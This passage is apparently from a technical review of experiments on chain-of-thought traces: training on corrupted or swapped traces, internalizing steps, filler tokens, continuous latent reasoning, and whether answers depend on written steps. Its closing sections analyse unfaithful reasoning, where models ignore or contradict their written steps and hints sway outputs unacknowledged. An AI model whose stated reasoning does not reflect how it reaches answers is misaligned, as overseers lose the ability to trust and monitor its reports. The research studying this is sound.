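| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

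Incorrect traces beat correct ones in three of the seven comparisons. In five of the seven, correct traces did worse than no trace, so incorrect traces had no benefit to preserve. The only large benefit from correct traces was for Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, a set of real search queries, and incorrect traces kept about three-quarters of it.

Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learned the layout of the traces and ignored the content, but one of their measurements fits this poorly. On CoTemp, the small Llama model trained on wrong facts scored 74 percent for picking out the relevant fact in its traces, close to the 79 percent scored by the model trained on correct facts. Training on wrong facts should not produce such a high score, so either the measure is lenient or some useful content remained.

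### Changing the numbers or the order

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long, correct mathematical traces from a reasoning model. The traces included false starts, checks and changes of approach. Fine-tuning raised the model's average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 54.2 to 66.3 percent. To separate the effects of content and structure, the researchers then altered the traces in several ways and repeated the training.

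| Change to the training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Traces that end in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| All words such as "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5% |
| 67% of steps replaced with steps from other problems | 52.0% |
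| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. The small differences in the table are unreliable, since removing 20 percent of the keywords did more harm than removing half of them. The large differences show that a model can learn from traces full of wrong digits but gains almost nothing from correct steps in the wrong order.

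Kambhampati and colleagues cite these results as support for their position, but the results only partly fit it. A shuffled trace loses the relation between one step and the next, which is part of what a derivation means, though it keeps the usual phrases, the length and the general appearance of mathematical work. Steps from other problems are the closest equivalent to the swapped maze traces, and in this experiment, fine-tuning on them left the model worse than it was before.

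Smaller models show a similar pattern. In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) found that a model could learn addition perfectly from traces in which 70 percent of the digits were corrupted, though errors that carried over into later steps did much more damage.

### Tasks in which the content carries the signal

Parity is a clear counterexample to the general claim that form matters more than meaning. Each token of a running-parity trace normally correlates with one secret bit, but if the trace comes from a different input, that correlation averages zero. The answer is also unrelated to the swapped trace, so the learner is back to predicting the answer directly from the input. Chaining facts also depends on the content of the steps, and Yao and colleagues found that wrong bridge entities did serious harm even at low rates.

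A follow-up to the maze study, by a group that includes Kambhampati, also found that content mattered. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models with 124 million parameters from scratch on iGSM, a set of artificial school word problems. A problem might give the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs in each manatee, and ask for the total number of organs. All arithmetic is modulo 23. A program can check every trace against the quantities each step should use.

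On problems with up to 15 operations, the size used in training, the model with correct traces got nearly every answer right. Models with swapped traces scored 81.7 percent, below the 87.6 percent of models without any trace. On problems with 20 operations, the scores were 83.3 percent with correct traces, 16.5 percent with swapped traces and 18.0 percent with none. A model that always answered zero would score about 15 percent. Swapped traces therefore did not help on this task as they had in mazes, and Puduppully and colleagues conclude that the meaning of traces appears to matter for generalization.

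They suggest that the two tasks differ in the computation they require. The new kinds of maze change the grid's layout but not its size, whereas longer word problems need more operations in sequence. The form of the answer may matter too. An iGSM answer is one number, but a maze plan lists every move, so it provides step-by-step supervision even when the trace is useless.

The same experiments show that a trace can be useful without passing a strict check. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the tokens in only the first part of each training trace. With about 30 percent of the sentences scrambled, the model got 74.9 percent of 15-operation problems right, although none of its traces was valid. The model without traces got 24.7 percent right. However, the scrambled part still contained the right names and values, and the final steps were readable.

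Even the model trained only on correct traces wrote invalid ones for 31.6 percent of its correct answers at 23 operations. In nearly half of these cases, the model used the wrong quantity at some step, but the error had no effect because the two quantities had the same value or a later multiplication by zero removed the difference. The model may still have used the written calculation to reach these answers, so validity is a poor test of whether a model used its trace. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that inserting hints into a model's trace sharply changed its final output, which is direct evidence that content can matter at test time.

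### Skills the model already has

A pretrained model may already be able to solve a problem and need only training that gets it to use that ability. Corrupted traces could then help without teaching it anything about the task. In the appendix of *Beyond Semantics*, for example, Qwen3-8B solved 1.3 percent of Wilson mazes before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 50,000 examples, it solved 99.7 percent with no traces, 100 percent with correct traces and 98.0 percent with swapped traces, so swapped traces added nothing to training on answers alone. Correct traces had a clear advantage on depth-first mazes, which were not in the training data. The model solved 99.3 percent of these with correct traces, 78.2 percent with no traces and 76.6 percent with swapped traces. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen may have seen such mazes before and needed only to learn the answer format.

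Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) studied the same question with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They took correct solutions to GSM8K word problems, introduced an error into one step and carried it through the rest of the solution. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on 361 mixtures that varied in the type, place and frequency of the errors and in whether the final answer was also wrong. They counted a question as solved if either of two attempts was right. After fine-tuning alone, models trained on clean data solved 43.6 percent of the questions, and those trained only on corrupt examples solved an average of 13.8 percent, so content mattered at that stage. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, both groups reached about 60 percent.

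Misra and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on only eight three-line examples, each with a false sum such as 655 + 115 = 26, before applying GRPO. The final score was 69.3 percent, compared with 35.0 percent for GRPO without any fine-tuning. They interpret this to mean that the model learns the form from fine-tuning and finds the reasoning through reinforcement learning. The program that marked the answers accepted only one exact layout, so some of the gain may come from learning that layout. The model also seems to have had much of the ability already, because with GRPO and no fine-tuning it solved 80.1 percent of the questions when it had 32 attempts at each. Fine-tuning on eight examples with correct sums led to a score of only 60.9 percent, which suggests that results can vary by several points for reasons unrelated to correctness.

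Traces may also help because their wording is familiar to the model. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on traces written by a larger model. The models often learned more from these traces than from correct human solutions, even when the traces ended in wrong answers. The researchers attribute this to wording closer to what the models would write themselves and to the many valid steps in the failed solutions. Rewording the human solutions with a language model also helped, which supports the explanation about wording. But on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle that the models could barely solve beforehand, Gemma-2-2B scored 36 percent after training on traces with correct answers and 16 percent after training on traces with wrong ones.

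Prior ability cannot explain the original maze result, because those models started from random weights. This result is therefore the strongest evidence for the view and the hardest to explain.

### Four explanations and an experiment to separate them

One possibility is that even an irrelevant trace gives the model more computation, because each extra token adds a position at which it can process information about the maze. Filler tokens might have the same effect.

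Another possible explanation is regularization, which means anything in training that discourages memorization. A model that must predict long, varied traces as well as plans is less free to fit its weights to individual answers.

The trace may also act as a recognizable format that prepares the model to answer. Kambhampati and colleagues offer a speculative version of this idea, in which the trace is an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. It is useful whenever

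P(correct answer | task + addition) > P(correct answer | task),

and the addition need not mean anything to a person.

Finally, a swapped trace can teach the model about the task even though it is irrelevant to the problem it is paired with. An A* trace from the wrong maze is still a correct record of a search through another maze. Each new cell is next to the cell that A* has just closed and one move farther from the start. To predict these entries, the model has to learn how coordinates fit together on a grid, which it also needs for writing a plan.

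One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would train the maze model from scratch on four kinds of trace of equal length: correct, swapped, swapped with the coordinates randomized, and a single repeated filler token. Valmeekam and colleagues compared only the first two. Each model would also learn to skip the trace and write the plan when it received a special token. *Dualformer* has already shown that this kind of control works.

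If filler tokens help as much as swapped traces, and the benefit disappears when the model skips them, the extra computation is probably responsible. If swapped traces help but traces with randomized coordinates do not, the model is learning from the regularities of the grid. If traces with randomized coordinates help just as much, and the benefit remains when the model skips the trace, regularization is more likely. A benefit from format should also disappear when the model skips the trace, so distinguishing it from extra computation would take one more condition, a short, fixed template with the same layout but far fewer tokens.

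## Whether the benefit survives when the written steps are removed

If written steps help mainly by adding computation, removing them should remove the gain. But if they help mainly by guiding gradient descent, the model may keep the gain without them, because that guidance is needed only during training.

Deleting the written steps only after training is an unfair test of whether their benefit survives. When He and colleagues did this to small transformers trained to combine group operations step by step, accuracy fell to chance on every group, including those a fixed-depth circuit can handle. But these models had never been trained to answer without the steps. A fairer test removes the steps while training continues, so the weights can adjust.

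### Removing the trace a few tokens at a time

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced a method of this kind called stepwise internalization. One of its examples is 12 × 34, written with the digits of every number in reverse order. The trace gives the partial products, 12 × 4 = 48 and 12 × 30 = 360, as "8 4 + 0 6 3", and the answer, 408, is "8 0 4".

1. Train the model on the full trace and the answer.
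2. At update t, leave out the first s(t) = ⌊Δ × t / T⌋ tokens of the trace, where T is the number of updates in one pass through the data and Δ is the number of tokens to remove per pass. Train on whatever remains. In the example, the target soon begins "4 + 0 6 3", then "+ 0 6 3".
3. Whenever s(t) rises, reset the optimizer, because its running statistics describe gradients from the old target.
4. About 2 percent of the time, leave out one or more extra tokens, which prepares the model for the next stage.
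5. Continue until only the answer is left, then train on that.

Accuracy on seven-digit multiplication collapsed and did not fully recover when the researchers omitted step 3 or step 4, removed 16 tokens per pass instead of 8, or started from the end of the trace.

| Task and model | Direct answer | Internalized | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 29% | 100% | 100% |
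| 5-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 9-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

A typical trace for nine-digit multiplication has 246 tokens, and GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers. Yet nearly all the benefit survived without the written steps, so one pass through the layers was deep enough for the task, and direct-answer training had failed to find suitable weights. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by examining the internals of a model trained by internalization. That model had learned the long-range dependencies that multiplication requires, which standard training does not push a transformer to learn.

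Much less of the benefit survived on the word problems in GSM8K. GPT-2 Small kept about 60 percent of its gain from written steps, Mistral about 43 percent and Phi-3 only about 7 percent. Phi-3 is far larger than GPT-2 Small, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain its result.

GPT-2 Small also failed to internalize the whole trace for 11-digit multiplication, although it kept over 70 percent accuracy with part of the trace removed. Deng and colleagues mention other researchers who taught GPT-2 Small up to 14-digit multiplication without steps, by mixing short and long problems in the training data, so the model's 12 layers are probably sufficient and the training procedure is the more likely cause. That procedure was fragile. With a faster removal schedule, one model solved the task and another, trained identically except for the random seed, failed.

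### A proof for parity

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that a schedule of this kind works for parity. They use Kim and Suzuki's binary tree of two-bit parities and a transformer with one layer for each level of the tree, or log₂ k layers for k secret bits. They replace tokens with zeros instead of deleting them, so the sequence keeps its length. They also remove a whole level of the tree at once, which takes log₂ k stages instead of the k − 1 needed to remove one token at a time.

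With eight secret bits, the trace has seven tokens: four parities of two bits, two parities of four bits, and the answer.

| Stage | Tokens replaced by zeros | Tokens still shown | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 7 | 7 | Layer 1 learns the four two-bit parities |
| 2 | 4 of 7 | 3 | Layer 2 learns the two four-bit parities |
| 3 | 6 of 7 | 1, the answer | Layer 3 learns the parity of all eight bits |

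Each stage is one gradient update on a fresh batch. In the first stage, as in Kim and Suzuki's proof, the gradient for each two-bit parity is largest on the two positions the model should combine. Rounding the attention weights to whole numbers then leaves positive weight on those two positions and zero on the rest.

In stage 2, the four lowest positions of the tree contain only zeros, but layer 1 now computes the missing parities in its hidden states. Layer 2 therefore has the same problem layer 1 had, with hidden states in place of written tokens, and one update again solves it. Layer 3 does the same in stage 3. The earlier layers don't change, because their outputs lie where the fixed feedforward function is flat, so their gradients are tiny and rounding cancels any change. At test time, all seven positions contain zeros and the model produces the answer in one pass.

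The theorem requires on the order of n^(2+ε) examples per stage, for any constant ε > 0. The total is about n^(2+ε) log k, which is within a logarithmic factor of what Kim and Suzuki needed for a model that writes the steps. In an experiment with 16 secret bits out of 30, a four-layer model reached 100 percent accuracy. Its loss jumped at the start of each new stage, then quickly returned almost to zero. In each layer, attention settled on the correct pairs.

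### Does depth replace trace length?

In this theorem, three layers replace a trace of seven tokens. For 1,024 secret bits, 10 layers would replace 1,023 tokens. Depth only has to match the height of the tree because the model can compute all the parities on a level at once. The zeros help by keeping a position for each result. A trace in which every step depended on the previous one would not compress like this.

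Huang and colleagues also build the match between layers and levels into the model. Fixed gates let each layer write only at its own level of the tree, and an attention mask stops a position from reading its own level or any above it. They prove that training can fill in this arrangement, but an ordinary transformer might learn a different one.

A second theorem shows that the extra layers are not essential. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn parity with a full trace, then learn to compute the answer directly as the trace is removed one token at a time. One layer is enough in principle because a model can add up the secret bits and then apply a function that separates odd totals from even ones. So for parity, a model trained on a trace can end up using a different method from the one written in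 the trace.

Their experiments support the same conclusion. They trained transformers to track a running state, such as a total modulo some number, over as many as 25 inputs, and then removed the written intermediate states. With the same number of parameters, wide models internalized these states more often than deep ones did. This suggests that the models did not simply move the written steps into successive layers, which should have favored the deep models.

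Internalization also hurt generalization. When Tsilivis and colleagues tested the models on inputs whose totals were skewed compared with the training data, accuracy fell as more of the trace was removed. They suspect that the models had switched to shortcuts that exploit parallel computation. A model can therefore keep its gain on familiar inputs while losing some of the general procedure, as one would expect if written steps also teach reusable operations.

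### Replacing the steps with dots

Another way to remove the steps is to replace each of their tokens with a meaningless one, such as a dot. The dots carry no information about the problem, so any benefit at test time must come from the extra computation at those positions.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested whether the benefit survives on a task called 3SUM. The model has to decide whether any three entries in a list add up to zero, with each digit added separately modulo 10. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the last three add up to 00. The written steps give the sum of every pair: 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90. Adding 10, which is in the list, to the last sum gives 00. No pair sum depends on any other, so a model could compute all six in parallel, at six dots in place of the written steps.

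"Let's Think Dot by Dot" trained a four-layer transformer on 10 million examples, half with written reasoning steps and half with dots in place of those steps. On lists of 12 three-digit entries, the model was always right when given dots. A model trained only on direct answers, with five times as many passes through the data, scored 66 percent, which is close to guessing.

The dots helped only when training also included worked examples of a method that the model could carry out in parallel. Models trained on dots alone scored about 71 percent on lists of 14, no better than models that answered directly. Pfau and colleagues also tried traces in which later calculations depended on earlier results, as in most human working. Training on these traces gave no benefit on sequences with dots in eight of nine runs, and in the ninth the model hardly used the dots.

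This result partly supports both accounts. The extra positions added useful computation at test time, but the model learned to use them only from meaningful steps. The result also counts against the idea that form alone is enough, at least on this task. However, dots add no serial steps, because a dot is the same whatever the model has computed. A transformer therefore stays within TC⁰ even with a polynomial number of dots.

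The commercial models that other researchers had tested by 2024 gained nothing from dots, but some newer ones benefit. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that dots or counting sequences raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight model, from 31 to 61 percent on small systems of equations. Nobody had trained the model specifically to use filler, though its prompt included five examples with it. The intermediate values appeared in the hidden states at the filler positions, in the same order as they form within a single pass without filler. This fits the view that dots spread one pass over more positions without adding serial steps. It is unclear what in the model's training taught it to use filler.

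### Vectors in place of words

Continuous chain of thought removes the words but keeps the serial passes. After each pass, the model uses the final layer's vector as its next input instead of choosing a token. Training usually replaces the written steps gradually, much as stepwise internalization removes them. One vector replaces the first step, then two vectors replace the first two steps, and so on.

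A vector can represent several possibilities at once. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, studied how a model learns to use this. The question lists one-way links between nodes, and the model must say which of two destinations can be reached from a starting node. A model that writes tokens has to follow one path at a time and may choose badly. A model that reasons with vectors can hold a weighted sum of every node reached so far, called a superposition, and extend all the paths together.

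The search depends on a number μ, which measures how strongly the current vector attends to links that start from a node it already contains. In the next vector, the weight of node v is

(current weight of v) + μ × (total current weight of the nodes that link to v).

If μ is zero, the search never moves. If μ is very large, nearly all the probability goes to whichever node has the most incoming links, and the other paths are lost.

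The training data show only one correct path for each problem, so it is surprising that the model keeps the alternatives. The proof explains this by following μ during training. Its rate of change is proportional to

d − F(μ),

where d is the number of links from nodes already reached to the correct next node, and F(μ) is the average of the same number over the model's predictions. Suppose the correct node has one such link and a wrong one has two. As μ grows, the predictions shift toward the wrong node and F(μ) rises. When F(μ) reaches 1, μ stops growing, and both nodes still have some weight. If the correct node is the one with the most links, μ has no such limit. It also grows forever if training rewards every reachable node equally.

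In a two-layer transformer trained on these problems, the measured counterpart of μ rose for about 125 passes through the data, then leveled off, and the trained model answered 96.2 percent of test questions correctly. The proof covers a narrower case, in which attention is linear and the first layer has already learned to copy the links.

### Why training on the answer alone fails

*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-2 could learn to use the vectors' extra passes from final answers alone. On an enlarged version of GSM8K, two designs trained this way reached 9.8 and 18.3 percent accuracy, compared with 18.7 percent for direct answers without the vectors and 43.1 percent for written steps.

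The first of the six vectors received most of the gradient from the answer, and the later ones received very little. The vectors also drifted away from the embeddings of written steps. The validation loss improved at first and then got worse, which suggests that the model came to rely on the first few vectors and never learned to distribute the computation across the rest.

Accuracy rose to 31.2 percent when the model was trained to write out the remaining steps after its vectors. After two vectors, for example, it would write the third step and everything after it, so the latest vector received a training signal from the text immediately following. A control that introduced the vectors just as gradually but trained only on answers stayed at 18.7 percent. Accuracy reached only 24.7 percent without resetting the optimizer, which also mattered in stepwise internalization.

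Also adding a small decoder that had to recover the text of each step from its vectors raised accuracy to 39.1 percent with two vectors per step. This preserved more than four-fifths of the gain from written steps. Requiring each vector to match the average embedding of the words in its step lowered accuracy to 23.2 percent. The decoder gave no benefit when the model trained only on final answers.

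### Longer traces

Most of these successes involve short traces. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (Yerram, He and Choi, 2026) compares two methods on traces of different lengths. In CODI, the model generates a fixed number of vectors and learns to match the hidden states of a teacher that reads the written steps. In C-MTP, the paper's own method, each vector is the average embedding of a few consecutive trace tokens (two in this comparison), and the model learns to predict those tokens. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B.

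| Training traces | Average written length | Written steps | CODI | C-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, equations only | 27 tokens | 61.9% | 53.0% | 53.3% |
| GSM8K, full sentences | 70 tokens | 53.7% | 47.8% | 43.5% |
| MATH, model-written solutions | 350 tokens | 23.8% | 9.9% | 7.4% |

On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, accuracy was roughly 65 percent lower than with written steps across both methods and the two models tested. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, it fell from 52.8 percent to about 14 percent with either method. Giving CODI 20 vectors instead of 10 slightly reduced its accuracy.

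Yerram and colleagues conclude that tests on short traces overstate how well these methods work. Length may not be the whole reason, because the MATH problems are also harder. On GSM8K, where the problems stayed the same and only the wording of the traces got longer, CODI kept about 86 percent of the accuracy of written steps with the short traces and 89 percent with the longer ones. C-MTP kept a smaller share with the longer traces. In its outputs, the model often got the words right but made an arithmetic error and then had to build on it, which may explain the drop. The comparison also includes no direct-answer model for MATH, so we can't tell how much of the benefit of the steps remained there.

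### Tasks that fit in the network's depth and tasks that do not

Networks that internalized the steps for parity and nine-digit multiplication can now solve these tasks in one forward pass, so their layers can do the work that the written steps did. Direct-answer training failed even though the same layers were available, so for these tasks the steps were mainly a training signal rather than a source of added computation.

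The rotation problem from He and colleagues' work is different. If the conjecture behind their ceiling is correct, the written steps supply computation that training cannot replace, so neither a removal schedule nor a fixed budget of six or ten vectors can preserve accuracy on long enough sequences. Some internalization should still be possible on shorter sequences, which the deeper models could follow without a written trace.

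The GSM8K result is harder to explain. Removing the steps eliminated much of the benefit, but a shortage of layers seems an unlikely cause because the traces in Deng and colleagues' data were only about 20 tokens long. Nobody has calculated how well a model could possibly do on such problems without written steps, so the loss could come from the removal procedure, the models or the task.

A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it writes each token, could overcome the depth limit without a full written trace if the number of loops can grow with the problem. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a construction in which each written token stands for several steps of hidden computation. But ordinary next-token training does not directly supervise the hidden steps, so the model may have trouble learning them even though it has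 enough computation to carry them out.

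## Whether the answer comes to depend on the written steps

Removing the steps shows whether a model can do without them, but not whether it uses them when they are present. A model that writes "65 72 68 Bob" may have compared the three numbers or worked out "Bob" directly from the question. Two studies tested this by following small transformers through training, and their results seem to conflict. Pengmei and colleagues found that early in training, models often gave right answers after writing wrong steps, but that this mismatch later disappeared. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, found models that used the written step at first and later ignored it.

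### Agreement and dependence

Researchers use "faithfulness" for two different properties. One is agreement, meaning the trace is correct and fits the answer, which a reader can check from the output. The other is dependence, meaning a different trace would have led to a different answer. Checking dependence requires an intervention, such as changing Bob's 72 to 60.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) distinguish three requirements in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. A trace is sufficient if the answer can be predicted from the trace alone, complete if the question adds no information about the answer beyond what the trace gives, and necessary if changing the trace changes the answer. Only necessity has to be tested by intervening on the trace. The trace "65 72 68" is neither sufficient nor complete, because the names appear only in the question, but the model may still need it to answer.

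Interventions can also mislead. Jia and colleagues compared two language models on questions where an added hint had changed the answer. One model acknowledged the hint in 89 percent of its traces and the other in 54 percent. The researchers also hid each trace when the model computed its answer and measured how much the answer probabilities changed. By this measure, the model that acknowledged the hint more often appeared to depend less on its trace.

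### A gap that opens and closes

Pengmei and colleagues measure agreement. Their unfaithfulness gap is

answer accuracy − full-sequence accuracy.

Answer accuracy measures only whether the answer is right, while full-sequence accuracy requires every token of the trace and the answer to be right. If a model gets 80 percent of answers right but only 55 percent of full sequences, 25 percent of its outputs have a right answer but a wrong trace.

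On held-out entities, the gap between answer accuracy and full-sequence accuracy was near zero at first, when the models got neither answers nor traces right. It then widened to a peak because answer accuracy rose first, and closed late in training as full-sequence accuracy caught up. With four or five entities instead of three, the peak was higher and the gap closed later. More combined questions per single fact also widened the gap on comparisons, although the models learned sooner. Pengmei and colleagues conclude that the models find a shortcut to the answer before they follow the trace.

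The gap is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because a wrong trace can lead to the right answer. If the model writes "65 75 68", one height is wrong, but Bob is still the tallest. If we replace one of three written heights with a random one, the tallest person stays the same two-thirds of the time, ignoring ties. With five people, this happens 73 percent of the time.

A model that always answered from its written numbers would therefore show a gap until its recall was perfect. The gap could also grow with the number of entities. If each height is right 90 percent of the time, the whole trace is right 73 percent of the time for three people and 59 percent for five. Guessing also adds to the gap, because a model that picks one of three listed names at random is right a third of the time, whatever its trace. So a model could produce much the same pattern without any shortcut.

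For sorting, the scoring creates another problem, because answers get partial credit but full sequences do not. If a model writes a perfect trace and then puts only one of three names in the right place, it gets a third of the credit for its answer and none for the full sequence. This widens the gap between the two scores even though the trace contains no error. The problem matters because trace accuracy rose faster than answer accuracy in these experiments. Once 95 percent of sorting traces are correct, right answers after wrong traces can account for at most 5 points of the gap, and anything above that must come from partial credit.

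A closed gap also doesn't establish that the answer depends on the trace. A model that recalled the heights twice, once to write the trace and once to work out the answer, would show no gap even though its answer didn't depend on the trace. Dependence is still likely for sorting and chained lookups, because direct-answer training failed on the held-out entities. On comparisons, direct-answer models reached 91 percent, so a model can learn to answer with or without the trace, and the closed gap doesn't show which it does.

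### One written step and two ways to answer

Wang and colleagues chose a task that avoids some of this ambiguity. All the arithmetic is modulo 97, and a correct training line is

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The first expression is the question, the second is the written step, and 96 is the answer, because −1 wraps around to 96. Now suppose an experimenter changes 18 to 40 and lets the model finish:

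2 × 9 − 19 → 40 − 19 → ?

Wang and colleagues call it stepwise reasoning when a model computes the answer from the written step, which here gives 21. They call it skip-step reasoning when the model ignores the step and computes the answer from the question, which still gives 96. Unlike a wrong height, a wrong number here can't lead to the right answer through correct arithmetic, because subtracting 19 from different numbers always gives different results.

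Their consistency measures use the model's own output. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and writes a wrong step for 100 of them, but still gets 90 of those 100 answers right, along with all 900 others. The first measure is the share of wrong steps that lead to a right answer, here 90 percent. The second is the share of right answers that follow a wrong step, here 90 out of 990, or 9 percent. Pengmei and colleagues' gap would also be 9 points. All three figures are based on the same 90 cases, but only the first makes it obvious that wrong steps hardly affect the answer.

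The intervention measures show how a model's answers change when the first number in the written step is replaced with a random one. The non-flip rate is the share of questions for which the most probable answer stays the same, and KL divergence measures how much the answer probabilities shift. A stepwise model has a non-flip rate near zero and a large shift, while a skip-step model has a rate near 100 percent and almost no shift.

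### When the written step is unreliable

The models had three layers with two attention heads each. Wang and colleagues trained them on 2 million examples for 62,500 updates, or about 16 passes through the data, and added two kinds of noise. Prompt noise replaces one of the two numbers being multiplied in the question. Reasoning noise replaces the first number in the written step. The final answer always remains correct for the original question. Reasoning noise therefore produces lines such as

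2 × 9 − 19 → 40 − 19 → 96,

where the question predicts the answer and the step does not. Prompt noise does the reverse.

In the main run, the question was wrong in 1 percent of examples and the step in 10 percent. Training went through four phases.

| Phase | What determines the answer | Answer after 18 is changed to 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The model is still learning where operators and arrows go | None yet | Low |
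| Stepwise | The written step | 21 | About 90% |
| Mixed | Question and step together | Close to a random guess | About 90% |
| Skip-step | The question | 96 | About 99% |

The model learned the format within the first 1,000 updates. To identify the later phases, Wang and colleagues compared its answer probabilities with those of a perfect stepwise model, a perfect skip-step model and a uniform guess over all 97 numbers.

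The noise levels explain why the model eventually switches to relying on the question. The step alone gives the right answer in about 90 percent of the training examples, and the question alone in about 99 percent. The step is wrong and the question right in 9.9 percent of examples (0.99 × 0.1), while the reverse is true in 0.9 percent (0.01 × 0.9), so when the two disagree, the question is right 11 times as often as the step.

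When Wang and colleagues swapped the two noise levels, the other source became more reliable, and the model stayed in the stepwise phase. With 10 percent noise in both places, the sources were equally reliable, and the model stayed in the mixed phase. It still had not found the best prediction, which would divide most of the probability between the two candidate answers instead of spreading it over all 97 numbers. Wang and colleagues suspect that training got stuck at a local minimum or saddle point, where the gradient is little help in finding a better solution.

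### A bias toward the simpler rule

Without noise, the question and the step predict the answer equally well, so the training loss favors neither. The models still learned to use the step, and the non-flip rate was zero.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find the simpler of two rules that fit the data about equally well. Computing the answer from 18 − 19 takes one operation, while computing it from 2 × 9 − 19 takes two. The bias also makes the stepwise rule somewhat robust to noise. For each of four levels of prompt noise, from 1 to 50 percent, they varied the reasoning noise from 0.1 to 90 percent. The non-flip rate and the share of wrong steps followed by right answers stayed near zero up to a critical level of reasoning noise, then rose steeply. Models kept using the step at noise levels where skipping it would have given a slightly lower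 loss.

If the bias is responsible, making the question harder should raise the critical level. Wang and colleagues replaced the questions with expressions of the form (a + b) × c − d, which take three operations to answer directly but still only one after the written step. It then took more reasoning noise before models began to skip the step. The researchers also changed the modulus to 29, so the extra operation may not account for the whole effect.

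Position does not explain the model's preference for 18 − 19, which was the expression closest to the answer in the original order. When the researchers reversed the order, so that a training line read 18 − 19 → 2 × 9 − 19 → 96, the model still relied on 18 − 19. Changing that expression moved the answer probabilities by a KL divergence of 26.0, compared with 24.7 in the original order.

### Does the model check its own step?

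During the mixed phase of the main run, the model temporarily became less certain of its answers, even though the training loss kept falling. Wang and colleagues measured this as a rise in entropy, which is highest when all 97 answers are equally likely. The loss could still fall because a confident wrong answer can have a much higher loss than a uniform guess, whose loss is log 97, or about 4.6. The model therefore lowers its loss by becoming less certain when the question and step disagree, but its accuracy does not improve.

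The model must detect the disagreement to become unsure in the right cases. Wang and colleagues call this detection implicit self-verification. They compared the model's internal activity on consistent and inconsistent lines. The difference grew sharply during the mixed phase, both in the last layer's output and in its attention scores, then shrank as the model moved to skip-step reasoning.

This evidence is correlational, since Wang and colleagues did not alter the internal signal to see whether the uncertainty disappeared. The check also lowers the model's confidence without correcting anything. They suggest that such signals are a basis for self-correction in large language models, but their experiments do not test that.

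The phases also depended on the setup. A five-layer model passed through the early phases so quickly that the rise in entropy disappeared, and by 10,000 updates its answers did not depend on the step. Increasing the modulus to 113 brought the rise back. Across three training sets drawn from the same distribution, the timing of the phases varied, and training sometimes ended in a different phase.

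### Questions with a shortcut

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues looked for skipped steps on questions with a shortcut to the answer. The questions had the form (a − b) × c → d × c → answer, modulo 38, and the shortcut cases were those with c equal to 0, 2 or 19. When c is 0, for example, the answer is always 0.

The paper's main text reports a lower non-flip rate on these questions, but "lower" is probably a slip for "higher". The text interprets the result as more skipping, while by the paper's own definition a lower rate would mean less. The figure's caption also treats a large rate as the sign of shortcut use. The other measures fit this reading, since on shortcut questions wrong steps led to right answers more often and random changes to the step moved the answer probabilities less.

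A higher rate would still be poor evidence of skipping, because many of these answers do not change when the step does. Replacing d has no effect when c is 0. When c is 19, only whether d is odd or even matters, so a random replacement leaves the answer unchanged half the time. When c is 2, the answer stays the same about 5 percent of the time. A model that always followed the written steps would therefore have a non-flip rate of about 52 percent on the shortcut questions, compared with about 8 percent on the full set. The same arithmetic affects the other two measures. A better test would change d only in ways that change the correct result of the written step.

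### How both findings can hold

The most important difference between the two main studies is noise in the data. Pengmei and colleagues' traces were always correct, so nothing in the data pushed their models to stop using them. Wang and colleagues' models also kept using the written step when the data were clean or the noise was low. They switched to skip-step reasoning when the step was a clearly worse guide to the answer than the question was, a condition Pengmei and colleagues never created.

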